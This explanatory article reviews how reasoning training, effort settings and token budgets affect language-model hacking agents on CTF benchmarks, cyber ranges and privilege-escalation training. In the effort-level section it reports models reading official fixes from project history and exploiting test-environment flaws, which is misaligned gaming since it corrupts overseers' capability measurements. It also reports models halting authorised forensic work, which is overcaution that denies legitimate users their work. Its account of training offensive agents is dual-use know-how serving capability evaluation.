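# How reasoning training and inference-time compute affect AI performance in offensive security

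## What reasoning training, inference-time compute and hacking agents are

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems, usually with the owner's permission, to find their weaknesses before someone hostile does. Large language models can now do part of this work. Given a command line and a goal, a model can read code, look for a flaw, write code to exploit it and check whether it worked. Developers and governments measure how well models do this because criminals can use the skill as well as defenders, and the results may affect whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards.

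Two changes since 2024 affect models' scores on offensive security tasks. Developers began to train models to work through a problem at length before answering, and evaluators began to let models use far more computation on each task. It is not obvious how much each change contributes or which failures it fixes, and a safety decision can depend on the answer. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. (A token is the unit in which models read and write text, a short word or a piece of a longer one.) If the threshold for concern were 20%, the same model would fall below it when tested with 2 million tokens and above it with 50 million.

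### Reasoning training

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Reasoning training comes later and is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score depends on whether the final result is correct, and the model can write anything before giving that result.

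The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method openly in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, a model named R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. Fixed rules checked each one, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program against test cases. The algorithm then compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

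Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

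DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's answers still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include checking, backtracking and changes of approach. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that an ordinary model mostly can't match a reasoning model just by writing more. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the ordinary model GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the AIME with one answer per problem and 13.4% with a majority vote among 64. The reasoning model o1 scored 74.4% with one answer. The two models may differ in more than their reasoning training, but *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison. It tested Llama 70B, an ordinary model, against a version of it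 that had undergone distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case R1. Even with 256 samples per question, the ordinary model levelled off below the distilled version. The methods tested used no outside checker, however. Hacking tasks often provide one, so making many attempts with an ordinary model may help more there than in mathematics.

Reasoning training also affects how much computation a model can use afterwards. Developers cap the length of answers during training to save money, and *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) found that small models keep their answers short even after the cap is raised. After training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, one model beat its starting version by 34.8 percentage points on AIME problems when both were held to that length. When both were allowed 64,000 tokens, it trailed the starting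 version by 30.2 points, and its answers still averaged only about 5,000 tokens. Forcing it to continue reasoning did not raise its AIME score. The caps in that experiment were tight. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a limit of 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536, and the model's accuracy jumped after the increase. Still, when a model does no better with a larger token limit, the cause may be a training decision that the developer never published.

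### A hacking agent at work

A model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and the model and scaffold together make an agent. A plain agent's scaffold has little more than a command line, a loop and a short prompt.

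*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divides the loop into three parts. The model reads its memory and produces a response containing an action. The computer executes the action and returns an observation. The scaffold adds the response and the observation to the memory. The loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit.

Here is a toy example of the loop. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent must solve a security puzzle to recover a hidden string, the flag. Suppose the folder holds one file, message.txt, containing `synt{uryyb_jbeyq}`, and the agent knows from the prompt that flags begin with the word "flag". The brackets and underscore look intact, so the agent guesses that someone shifted the letters along the alphabet. It tries a shift of three places back and gets `pvkq{rovvy_gybvn}`, which is nonsense. Still suspecting a shift, it prints all 25 possibilities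 and finds `flag{hello_world}` among them.

In a hypothetical run, the instructions take 1,000 tokens, the model writes 300 at each step and each command returns 200.

| Call to the model | What the agent does | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | Opens message.txt | 1,500 | 300 |
| 3 | Guesses a shift of three and tests it | 2,000 | 300 |
| 4 | Revises the guess and prints every shift | 2,500 | 300 |
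| 5 | Submits the readable line | 3,000 | 300 |

The agent has written 1,500 tokens and read 10,000, because every call includes the whole history so far. The imbalance grows with each call, and at the same rates an agent that makes 100 calls writes 30,000 tokens and reads almost 2.6 million. Evaluators commonly count both, so a token budget that sounds enormous may allow fairly few actions.

Real runs follow much the same pattern. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which the model DeepSeek V3.2 mistakes a puzzle for ordinary RSA encryption and looks for factors of a large number. It finds none, goes back to the source code and works out that the number is prime, which makes the message easy to decrypt.

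A long enough run will exceed the context window, the most text a model can take in per call. Early scaffolds dealt with this by discarding history. The Cybench agent kept only its last three responses and observations, so it could lose the contents of a file it had opened four steps earlier. Newer scaffolds use compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier history with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, which the toy agent would reach after about 260 calls. Compaction lets a run continue for millions of tokens, but the summary may omit an important detail.

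### Four meanings of "more thinking"

A claim that a model did better with more thinking could refer to any of four things. The developer may have given the model reasoning training before the test. The evaluator may have raised its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before each action or answer. The evaluator may also have let it take more actions or started several independent attempts. The last three all increase inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. Many authors call this test-time compute and usually count it in tokens.

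These settings are easy to confuse. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues set effort to high and let the model think for up to 16,000 tokens per call. A separate token budget limited the total an agent could use in one attempt at a task to between 5 and 30 million tokens. An agent can therefore reach its thinking limit on a single hard step with nearly all of its token budget left.

Longer runs use compute serially, so the agent can build on what it has already found and fix its mistakes. Independent attempts use compute in parallel, and they help because one of them may get lucky. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten attempts at a task with a 10% success rate therefore have a 65% chance of at least one success, but extra attempts don't help on a task the agent can never solve.

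An average solve rate doesn't show this difference. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o one attempt at each of 85 beginner-level puzzles, and it solved 30%. If it had a 30% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them, but they solved only 50%. Most of the remaining puzzles were presumably too hard for that model and scaffold, so more attempts alone would have solved few of them.

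Parallel attempts also require a way to pick the right one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) studied ten models and found that agents often failed to gain from parallel attempts because they could not reliably choose the right answer among those they had produced. In a CTF, the flag shows which attempt succeeded, but a search for unknown flaws in real software has no flag. In such a search, an agent may return a fabricated finding, which is a reported vulnerability, exploit or result that does not exist or does not work.

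How best to divide a fixed budget between depth and breadth remains unsettled. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on open-ended optimisation problems. At first, continuing a session often improved results faster than starting afresh would have, but after the first few compactions it was no faster and often slower. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat both one long session and ten short ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, also found an intermediate split best. With a budget of 100 agents, parallel teams of ten beat agents working alone on 10 of a set of 12 tasks that included exploit development. Neither result transfers directly to CTFs, because an agent that has nearly found the flag scores zero, while partial improvement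 counts in an optimisation problem.

### What the tests measure

CTFs are the most common test because they are easy to run and score. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. The benchmark's creators took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve a task. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 tasks, most of which needed unavailable internet resources. By December 2024, their plain agent had solved 81 of the remaining 85, with up to five attempts at each, so the benchmark now does little to distinguish between strong models.

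Zhang and colleagues built Cybench, a harder benchmark, from 40 tasks in four professional-level competitions, covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous skills. They rated each task's difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They also broke each task into subtasks, questions that lead step by step to the flag, so an agent can earn partial credit.

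In a CTF, though, the organizers have planted the flaw and guaranteed that a solution exists. Each puzzle usually tests a single skill, and no defenders are trying to detect the attacker.

Tests of exploitation use flaws from real programs instead. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent receives the code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The code is realistic in content and scale, but the description makes the task easier than a real attack, where the attacker would first have to discover the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has 920 vulnerabilities and also covers discovery and repair. An attacker would still need to do more than trigger a flaw to break into a system.

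A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent must carry out a chain of attack steps. AISI built its ranges because CTFs lacked realism, complexity and defensive monitoring, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours, but an earlier AISI paper estimated 14, so such figures are rough. The ranges in the Mythos Preview evaluation had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents weren't penalized for setting off alerts, so success on them is evidence only about weakly defended networks.

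A single percentage is an incomplete description of any test result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends a capability curve, which plots success rate against the compute allowed. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on the model's capability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate such as 50% or 80%. It also depends on the compute allowed in the test. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded, so twenty attempts at $10 each with four successes cost $50 per success. Cost matters especially for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer cannot limit how much compute other people use to run it.

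### From 2024 to late 2025

The first reasoning models arrived when hacking agents were still weak. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. On Cybench in 2024, the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of tasks in a single attempt. GPT-4o solved 12.5% and o1-preview 10%, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Reasoning training may still have helped with hacking, since the agents had only 15 turns and a three-turn memory, and o1-preview had the highest score of the eight on subtasks. On the easier InterCode-CTF puzzles, with ten actions allowed, o1-preview solved 57% and GPT-4o 30%. Agents were further from completing ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that GPT-4o averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million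 tokens. Evaluators had good reason to keep budgets small in those years. Many models soon lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from errors and could not sustain a long plan, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Evaluators continued to believe this until late 2025, when AISI and the security company Irregular found that newer models could make use of much larger budgets.

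## Testing the same model with and without extended reasoning

Comparing a reasoning model with an older non-reasoning one is a poor way to find out what reasoning adds, because most such pairs, including o1-preview and GPT-4o, differ in other ways too. In the 2024 tests, o1-preview solved far more InterCode-CTF puzzles than GPT-4o but slightly fewer Cybench tasks.

A newer model may have a stronger base model, and its training data may include published solutions to the test puzzles. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai et al., 2026) gave models the written descriptions of 27 picoCTF challenges, without the files, and asked for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of them exactly. Models also differ in how well they use tools and in what they refuse to do. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper from the security company Alias Robotics, reports that leading models halted partway through authorised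 forensic work and cited usage policy. CTF scores don't distinguish a refusal from an inability to solve the task.

Trends over time also don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate that the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. The timing is consistent with reasoning driving the progress, but developers were also changing their base models, training data and tool training during those months.

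### Changing only the reasoning setting

Many current models have adjustable reasoning effort, and some let the user turn thinking off. An evaluator can therefore run the same model on the same tasks at two reasoning settings, while keeping the model version, prompt, scaffold, tools, sampling settings, number of attempts and number of flag submissions the same. A developer's published score is rarely suitable for one side of this comparison, because it may be the best of several attempts.

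This design measures the effect of extended reasoning during the test. It doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training, because a model with extended reasoning turned off still has what it learned from that training. Reasoning training could still have helped a great deal even if turning extended reasoning on or off made no difference.

The budget is hard to hold fixed because the same number of tokens allows different numbers of calls. Suppose the toy agent from the decoding example, which writes 300 tokens per call and gets 200 back, has a budget of 200,000 tokens for reading and writing combined. Without thinking, it can make 26 calls. If it also thinks for 2,000 tokens per call, it can make 22 calls when the scaffold discards the thinking each time, but only 11 when the scaffold keeps the thinking in the history, because the model then rereads all of it on every call. Fixing the number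 of calls instead gives the high-reasoning runs far more compute. A fixed token budget tests whether thinking is a good use of limited tokens. To test whether thinking adds capability, the evaluator needs a budget large enough that neither configuration runs out.

Changing the reasoning setting may not change how much a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that two models wrote about the same number of tokens on arithmetic problems at every effort level. A model with thinking switched off can also reason in its visible output. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) proposes measures for this, including how often a model writes out explicit inferences before its answer. Evaluators can catch both problems by recording the tokens used and reading some transcripts.

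Agents' results also vary from run to run, so a lower score at higher effort may not mean that overthinking did harm. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) changed only the effort setting for eight models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight tasks at extra-high effort that it had solved at high effort, and solved five that it had failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur 58% of the time. Across four runs of another benchmark, such reversals appeared about as often as chance would predict.

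### The Evolve-CTF experiment

Honarvar and colleagues made a large comparison of this kind in February 2026, using 14 puzzles from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites a Python puzzle's source code without changing what the code does. It can rename the variables and functions. It then inserts useless loops, conditionals, functions, comments, a mixture of all four, or nothing. Finally, it can pass the code through PyObfuscator, which encrypts the text strings and compresses the file. These choices give 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 variants of each puzzle, including the original, and the same method of attack works on all of them.

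The researchers tested nine models at their default settings and four of them again with high reasoning, which makes 13 configurations. They discarded a fifth pair, for DeepSeek V3.2, because of a bug in its tool calls. Each configuration attempted every variant five times, for a total of 24,960 runs. In each run, the agent had a command line, Python, three chances to submit the flag and 200,000 tokens.

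| Model | Default | High reasoning | Change (points) | 90% confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 56.1% | −4.3 | Don't overlap |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% | 52.4% | +6.0 | Don't overlap |
| Kimi K2 | 48.4% | 48.8% | +0.4 | Overlap |
| Qwen 3 Max | 48.9% | 47.6% | −1.3 | Overlap |

These percentages are scores from pairwise comparisons, not success rates. For each variant, the researchers averaged each configuration's five runs and compared that average with those of the other 12 configurations, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Gemini's 60.4% means that it beat a randomly chosen rival about 60% of the time, with ties counting as half. The score ignores margins, so a configuration that solves a variant in all five runs gets the same credit against a rival that solved it four times as against one that never did.

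The mean change is (−4.3 + 6.0 + 0.4 − 1.3) ÷ 4 = +0.2 points, and Honarvar and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning has little impact. That is a fair description of Kimi and Qwen, but the other two models changed more. One lost 4.3 points and the other gained 6.0, and these changes partly cancel out in the average. High reasoning moved GPT-5.1 from 12th place to fourth among the 13 configurations.

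Even those two changes are less certain than the intervals suggest. Variants of one puzzle share a solution, so 24 of them provide less evidence than 24 unrelated puzzles would. The paper highlights one family, in which the agent has to run a script and convert its output to binary, where reasoning helped GPT-5.1 substantially. Each family makes up a sixteenth of the score, so going from always failing to always succeeding on that family alone would add 6.25 points, slightly more than GPT-5.1's whole gain.

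### Why the test may have missed a benefit

Most of the variants were either too easy or too hard to show much difference. Honarvar and colleagues chose puzzles that 2025 models already solved reliably, which suited their main question of whether rewriting the code would cause failures. On ten of the 24 variant types, the 13 configurations together succeeded 81% to 98% of the time. On the 12 types that used PyObfuscator, they succeeded only 23% to 29% of the time, and much of that came from three puzzles that an agent can solve just by running the file. If they always solved those three, their success rate on the other 13 was about 5% to 12%. Only two variant types fell in between, at 56% and 64%.

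A test can hide the effect of reasoning effort if the model already scores at or near the maximum. In the software study *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the same score at all five effort levels on each of two programming tasks. The researchers had confirmed that the effort setting reached the model, but they did not conclude that effort doesn't matter, because the model already had full marks at its default setting.

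The token budget was another obstacle. In Evolve-CTF, 97.9% of failed runs ended at the 200,000-token limit, and only 1.1% ended with three wrong flags. Long tasks can require far more reasoning than that limit allows. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to build 47 computer games, and it completed 14.9% at low effort and 40.4% at high effort. At high effort, it averaged about 138,000 reasoning tokens per game. That reasoning alone would use more than two-thirds of Evolve-CTF's limit. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that about 8% of its cyber tasks needed a budget increase from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

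The experiment compared more reasoning with less, because agents in the default configurations also reasoned. The prompt told every agent to reason before acting and to explain how each tool call fitted its plan. DeepSeek V3.2, running without the high setting, worked out in its visible text that the supposed RSA number was prime. An agent that can reason in visible text between tool calls may gain less from extra hidden reasoning.

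On the obfuscated variants, agents also needed working tools more than long deduction. In one failed DeepSeek run, the agent quickly recognised that the code was compressed, but its decompression script contained a syntax error. It tried several other approaches before writing a correct script, and by then it had too few tokens left to finish. More thought or a quick test of the script might have prevented the error.

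Evolve-CTF suggests that high reasoning doesn't reliably improve performance over a default setting on short Python puzzles with a tight token limit. It is weak evidence about harder tasks with larger budgets.

### Other comparisons on security tasks

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) also found no overall benefit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 81.65 across eight tasks without extended thinking and 78.40 with it. Only two of the tasks involved attacking a simulated network. In the others, the model had to spot phishing, answer multiple-choice questions, or find or repair vulnerable code.

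Nearly all of the 3.25-point gap comes from one network built like a CTF, where Claude took over every machine with extended thinking off but 76.67% of them with it on. Across the other seven tasks, turning thinking on lowered the average score by only 0.4 points. The researchers ran each test five times, and the scores fit a network of six machines, so the agent with thinking probably missed seven machines out of 30, which could be the result of two bad runs.

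DefenderBench's broader claim that reasoning models don't outperform their counterparts has less support. The paper lists GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, among the reasoning models, and some of its averages are wrong. For instance, o4-mini's eight scores average 59.4, but the results table gives 50.8. DefenderBench also tested prompting models to think step by step before each action. On the two network tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 56.3% to 73.3% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 61.1% to 44.5%.

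Results from the 2026 tests of effort levels are also mixed. Benkraouda and colleagues used reverse-engineering CTFs, in which the agent must work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Opus 4.7 solved 51.7% at low effort, 48.3% at high and 44.8% at extra-high. OpenAI's coding model Codex improved from 24.1% at baseline to 34.5% at the highest setting, and GPT-5 from 36.4% to 43.6%, although both did worse at medium than at baseline. Each challenge was run only once, and Opus's percentages fit a set of either 29 or 58 challenges, so its whole decline amounts to two or four solves.

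*SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities, found a clearer gain. With feedback on its attempts, GLM-5.1 passed 25.0% of trials at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, it passed 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. Each setting had 60 trials, so the 13-point gain from low to high effort with feedback has a standard error of roughly 8 points. But high effort did best both with and without feedback, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Mayoral-Vilches found almost no effect on Cybench, where switching on extended thinking changed the results of two large models by at most one of 171 subtasks. However, the agents had only five steps per subtask, which left them little chance to act on a better plan.

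Given such uneven results, testing at only one effort level can be misleading. OpenAI's preview system card for GPT-5.6 plots performance across effort levels instead of giving a single score. In an update that August, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at maximum effort to get an upper bound. But the highest setting may not give the highest score, as Opus 4.7's results suggest. An evaluator who wants an upper bound would do better to test several levels and then rerun the best one, since the top score among several noisy results is probably partly luck.

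An attacker can also raise the reasoning effort as needed. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and raised it only after a check showed that the attempt had failed. For every model and benchmark they tested, this did at least as well as always using the highest effort. Some of the advantage presumably comes from having several attempts. The method is easy to use in a CTF because the flag provides the check.

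### How longer reasoning can lower a score

More reasoning may lead a model to take fewer actions. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which did not test security, found that high effort improved five of six models but lowered the overall score of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 28 tasks that required initiative, Kimi wrote 26% more at high effort, but its tool calls fell from 89 to 54 per run and its pass rate fell from 52% to 27%.

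A cap on spending can make this worse, because more thinking at each step leaves money for fewer steps. In the Reveree tests, 85% of Opus's failures happened because the agent ran out of budget, normally $3 per challenge. Yet with a $5 cap, only about four of 28 failed runs succeeded, so a shortage of steps was probably not the main problem. A shortage of steps doesn't seem to explain Gemini's loss in Evolve-CTF either. On the variants that mixed all four kinds of inserted code, without renaming or obfuscation, Gemini's average rose from 7.2 tool calls by default to 8.2 with high reasoning, while the average for GPT-5.1, which improved, fell from 9.3 to 8.3.

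Long reasoning can also make a model too sure of a wrong idea. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, found that most models did better with thinking, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one example, Opus without thinking corrected a failed query by adjusting its parameters. With thinking, it changed several parameters at once on each attempt and never found the right combination. Some models became more confident in their first wrong answer and stopped responding to feedback. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that reasoned their way to a wrong answer instead of running code, or decided that a document was inaccessible without trying to open it. A hacking agent could fail in the same way by ruling out an attack it could have tested with a single command.

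Distraction is another possible cause, but the results did not appear to confirm it. Honarvar and colleagues added the high-reasoning configurations because earlier research had found that longer reasoning can hurt performance when a task contains irrelevant material. Evolve-CTF's useless code and comments were a good test of this.

Too little reasoning can also make a model inefficient. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and that running it with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much. Under a tight budget, a model with reasoning off might therefore fail a task that it could solve with more tokens.

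Higher effort can also inflate a score. On software repair tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix from the project's history in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in their test environments somewhat more often at high effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of the six models. A CTF agent with internet access could similarly look up a published solution. An evaluator comparing effort levels should block such searches or count flags found that way separately.

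## Training models to reason on security tasks

Researchers measure what training contributes by giving an open-weight model the same test before and after training it on security tasks. Switching extended reasoning on or off doesn't measure this, because the model's training stays the same.

### Rewards and transcripts

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks and an easy, reliable way to check whether an attempt worked, and hacking often provides both. In a CTF, a program can compare the agent's answer with the flag. In privilege escalation, an agent with an ordinary account on a machine tries to gain full control of it. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) checked whether the agent had succeeded by hiding a random secret in a file that only the administrator could read. Their software also generated fresh practice machines with new passwords,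 usernames and file locations, so a model couldn't succeed just by memorising these details.

The training resembles DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero, which reinforces above-average attempts and discourages the others. But here each score applies to a whole run of commands, so a pointless command in a successful run gets the same credit as the decisive one. Over thousands of runs, pointless commands appear in failures about as often as in successes, so their credit roughly cancels out, while the credit for useful habits builds up.

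Imitation is simpler than reinforcement learning. Researchers collect transcripts of successful runs, usually from a stronger model, and train the model to predict the next token in them. The model can learn techniques it would never have found alone, but it doesn't act during training. When it later makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation that the transcripts don't cover. Reinforcement learning gives it practice at recovering, but only on tasks that it already solves sometimes, so researchers often use imitation first.

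### Five experiments

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues used only imitation in both *Cyber-Zero* (2025) and *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) and *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning. Normann and colleagues used imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

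| Experiment | Model trained | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3 32B | Imitation | 323 CTF tasks from three benchmarks | 20.3% | 31.9% |
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3 32B | Imitation | The same three benchmarks | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | Generated cryptography puzzles, best of 8 attempts | 10% or 35% | 88% |
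| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | Reinforcement learning | Cybench, best of 3 attempts | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | Reinforcement learning | AutoPenBench, 33 penetration-testing tasks, best of 3 attempts | 3.0% | 24.2% |
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 12 privilege-escalation scenarios, 10 runs each | 40.8% | 79.2%, then 93.3% |

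All five found gains, but the percentages aren't comparable across tests, and some of the starting scores are uncertain. Muzsai and colleagues give a starting score of 35% in their introduction, but their results tables imply 10%. The 10% is for all 50 test puzzles, while they describe the score after training as a result on the easy ones. If 35% is the starting score on the easy puzzles, the gain was 53 percentage points, not 78.

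### What imitation taught

CTF-Dojo is a collection of 658 working CTF challenges, built from an archive that Arizona State University maintains. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted them. Where the researchers could find a published solution, they removed the flag and showed the model the rest as a hint. They kept only runs that captured the flag, at most two per challenge, which left 486 transcripts covering 274 challenges. They then deleted the hints from the transcripts before training. In a separate test on six models, such hints raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217.

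Cyber-Zero generated its training transcripts without running any challenges. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the hacker, while another used the published solution to simulate the terminal output. This produced 9,464 transcripts, about 19 times as many as CTF-Dojo had, but the resulting 32B model scored only 1.5 points higher than CTF-Dojo's. Transcripts from real machines may be more useful for training, or the extra simulated ones may have added little new information.

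Most of CTF-Dojo's gain came from the easy puzzles in InterCode-CTF, where the 32B model improved from 60.0% to 83.5%. On NYU CTF Bench, which uses university-level competition puzzles, it improved from 4.7% to 10.4%, and on Cybench it went from solving two of the 40 tasks to solving seven. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Cyber-Zero reports that the same model scored 65.9% on InterCode-CTF before training, and using that figure reduces CTF-Dojo's average gain from 11.6 points to 9.9.

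Some of the improvement may come from learning the command format used in the tests rather than from better hacking skills. The training transcripts followed the conventions of EnIGMA, a scaffold for security agents, and the tests used an improved version of it. A model without this training could therefore lose points for formatting its commands incorrectly.

The reasoning in a transcript also affects how well the student learns. Normann and colleagues trained the same 4B model on transcripts with different amounts of the teacher's reasoning. On newly generated machines, the model succeeded in 73.2% of 500 runs after training on the full reasoning, 58.2% with a shortened version and 56.4% with none. When the teacher had been shown the solution, training on its full reasoning gave 65.2%. Such a teacher takes steps that the student could not work out, and it shows less of the exploration and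 recovery from mistakes that the student will need. CTF-Dojo's hints might have had the same drawback, although they also produced successful runs on challenges that the models rarely solved without them.

### What reinforcement learning added

Normann and colleagues' experiment most clearly separates the effects of the two stages. Imitation added 38 points, and reinforcement learning added another 14. After imitation, the model often ran out of its 20 rounds, where a round is one call to the model plus the commands it issues. It succeeded in only five of ten runs in one scenario because it tested too few passwords, and in only four of ten in another because it was too slow to finish a multi-step attack. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in all ten runs of both scenarios.

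Kong and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same data, about 14,000 steps from published walkthroughs of practice machines. Imitation didn't improve the model's results, which stayed at three Cybench tasks and one AutoPenBench task. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for proposing the command that the expert had used, raised the totals to five and three. Adding practice on live InterCode-CTF puzzles raised them to six and eight. The trained model also used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench than the original, so it didn't improve simply by thinking for longer.

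These results cover few tasks, and imitation failed here but worked in the other experiments. The training data may explain the difference. The walkthroughs recorded experts' commands but not their thoughts, so another model invented a plausible thought for each command. CTF-Dojo and Normann et al. used complete runs in which a model had reasoned its own way to the solution.

The Chinese company Xiaomi trained a general model on a much larger scale, with security making up 4% of the tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models, which has one trillion parameters. If each batch had the same mix of tasks, the model made about 1,000 attempts at security tasks per training step, compared with 80 in Normann and colleagues' experiment. In each security task, the agent had to produce an input that triggered a known flaw in real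 software. Scores on Xiaomi's own security benchmark rose during training, but 68% of the tasks were coding, so the rise doesn't show how much the security tasks contributed.

### Does general reasoning training carry over?

If training on code and mathematics makes models better at hacking, a developer could unintentionally create a strong hacking model even without training it on security tasks.

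Muzsai and colleagues' baseline tests suggest that some of the skill carries over. They gave several general models the 50 cryptography puzzles, with eight attempts at each. Without tools, the reasoning model o3 solved 32% at least once, and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, solved 26%. When both could run Python, o3 solved 92% and GPT-4.1 solved 34%. Reasoning training may have helped o3 mainly by making it better at writing code, running it and using the output. But the two models differ in other ways, OpenAI has not published what it trained them on, and cryptography is the part of hacking closest to mathematics.

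Cyber-Zero, by contrast, concludes that software skills do not transfer to security. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to repair software. The 7B version solved no challenges on the three CTF benchmarks, and the 32B version averaged 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

That conclusion is too strong. The researchers inspected the 7B model's runs and found that it was failing to follow basic instructions, apparently because it had overfitted to software repair. After Cyber-Zero training, it scored 16.7%, and an ordinary Qwen2.5 7B model with the same training scored 16.8%. The repair training seems to have broken the model's ability to use an unfamiliar scaffold, but neither helped nor hurt once Cyber-Zero training fixed that problem. Fine-tuning a small model on one kind of transcript is also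 very different from large-scale reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem.

Training can avoid this kind of overfitting. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 on coding tasks in four simple scaffolds, and the model's average score on a software benchmark also rose from about 50% to 66% in three scaffolds not used in training.

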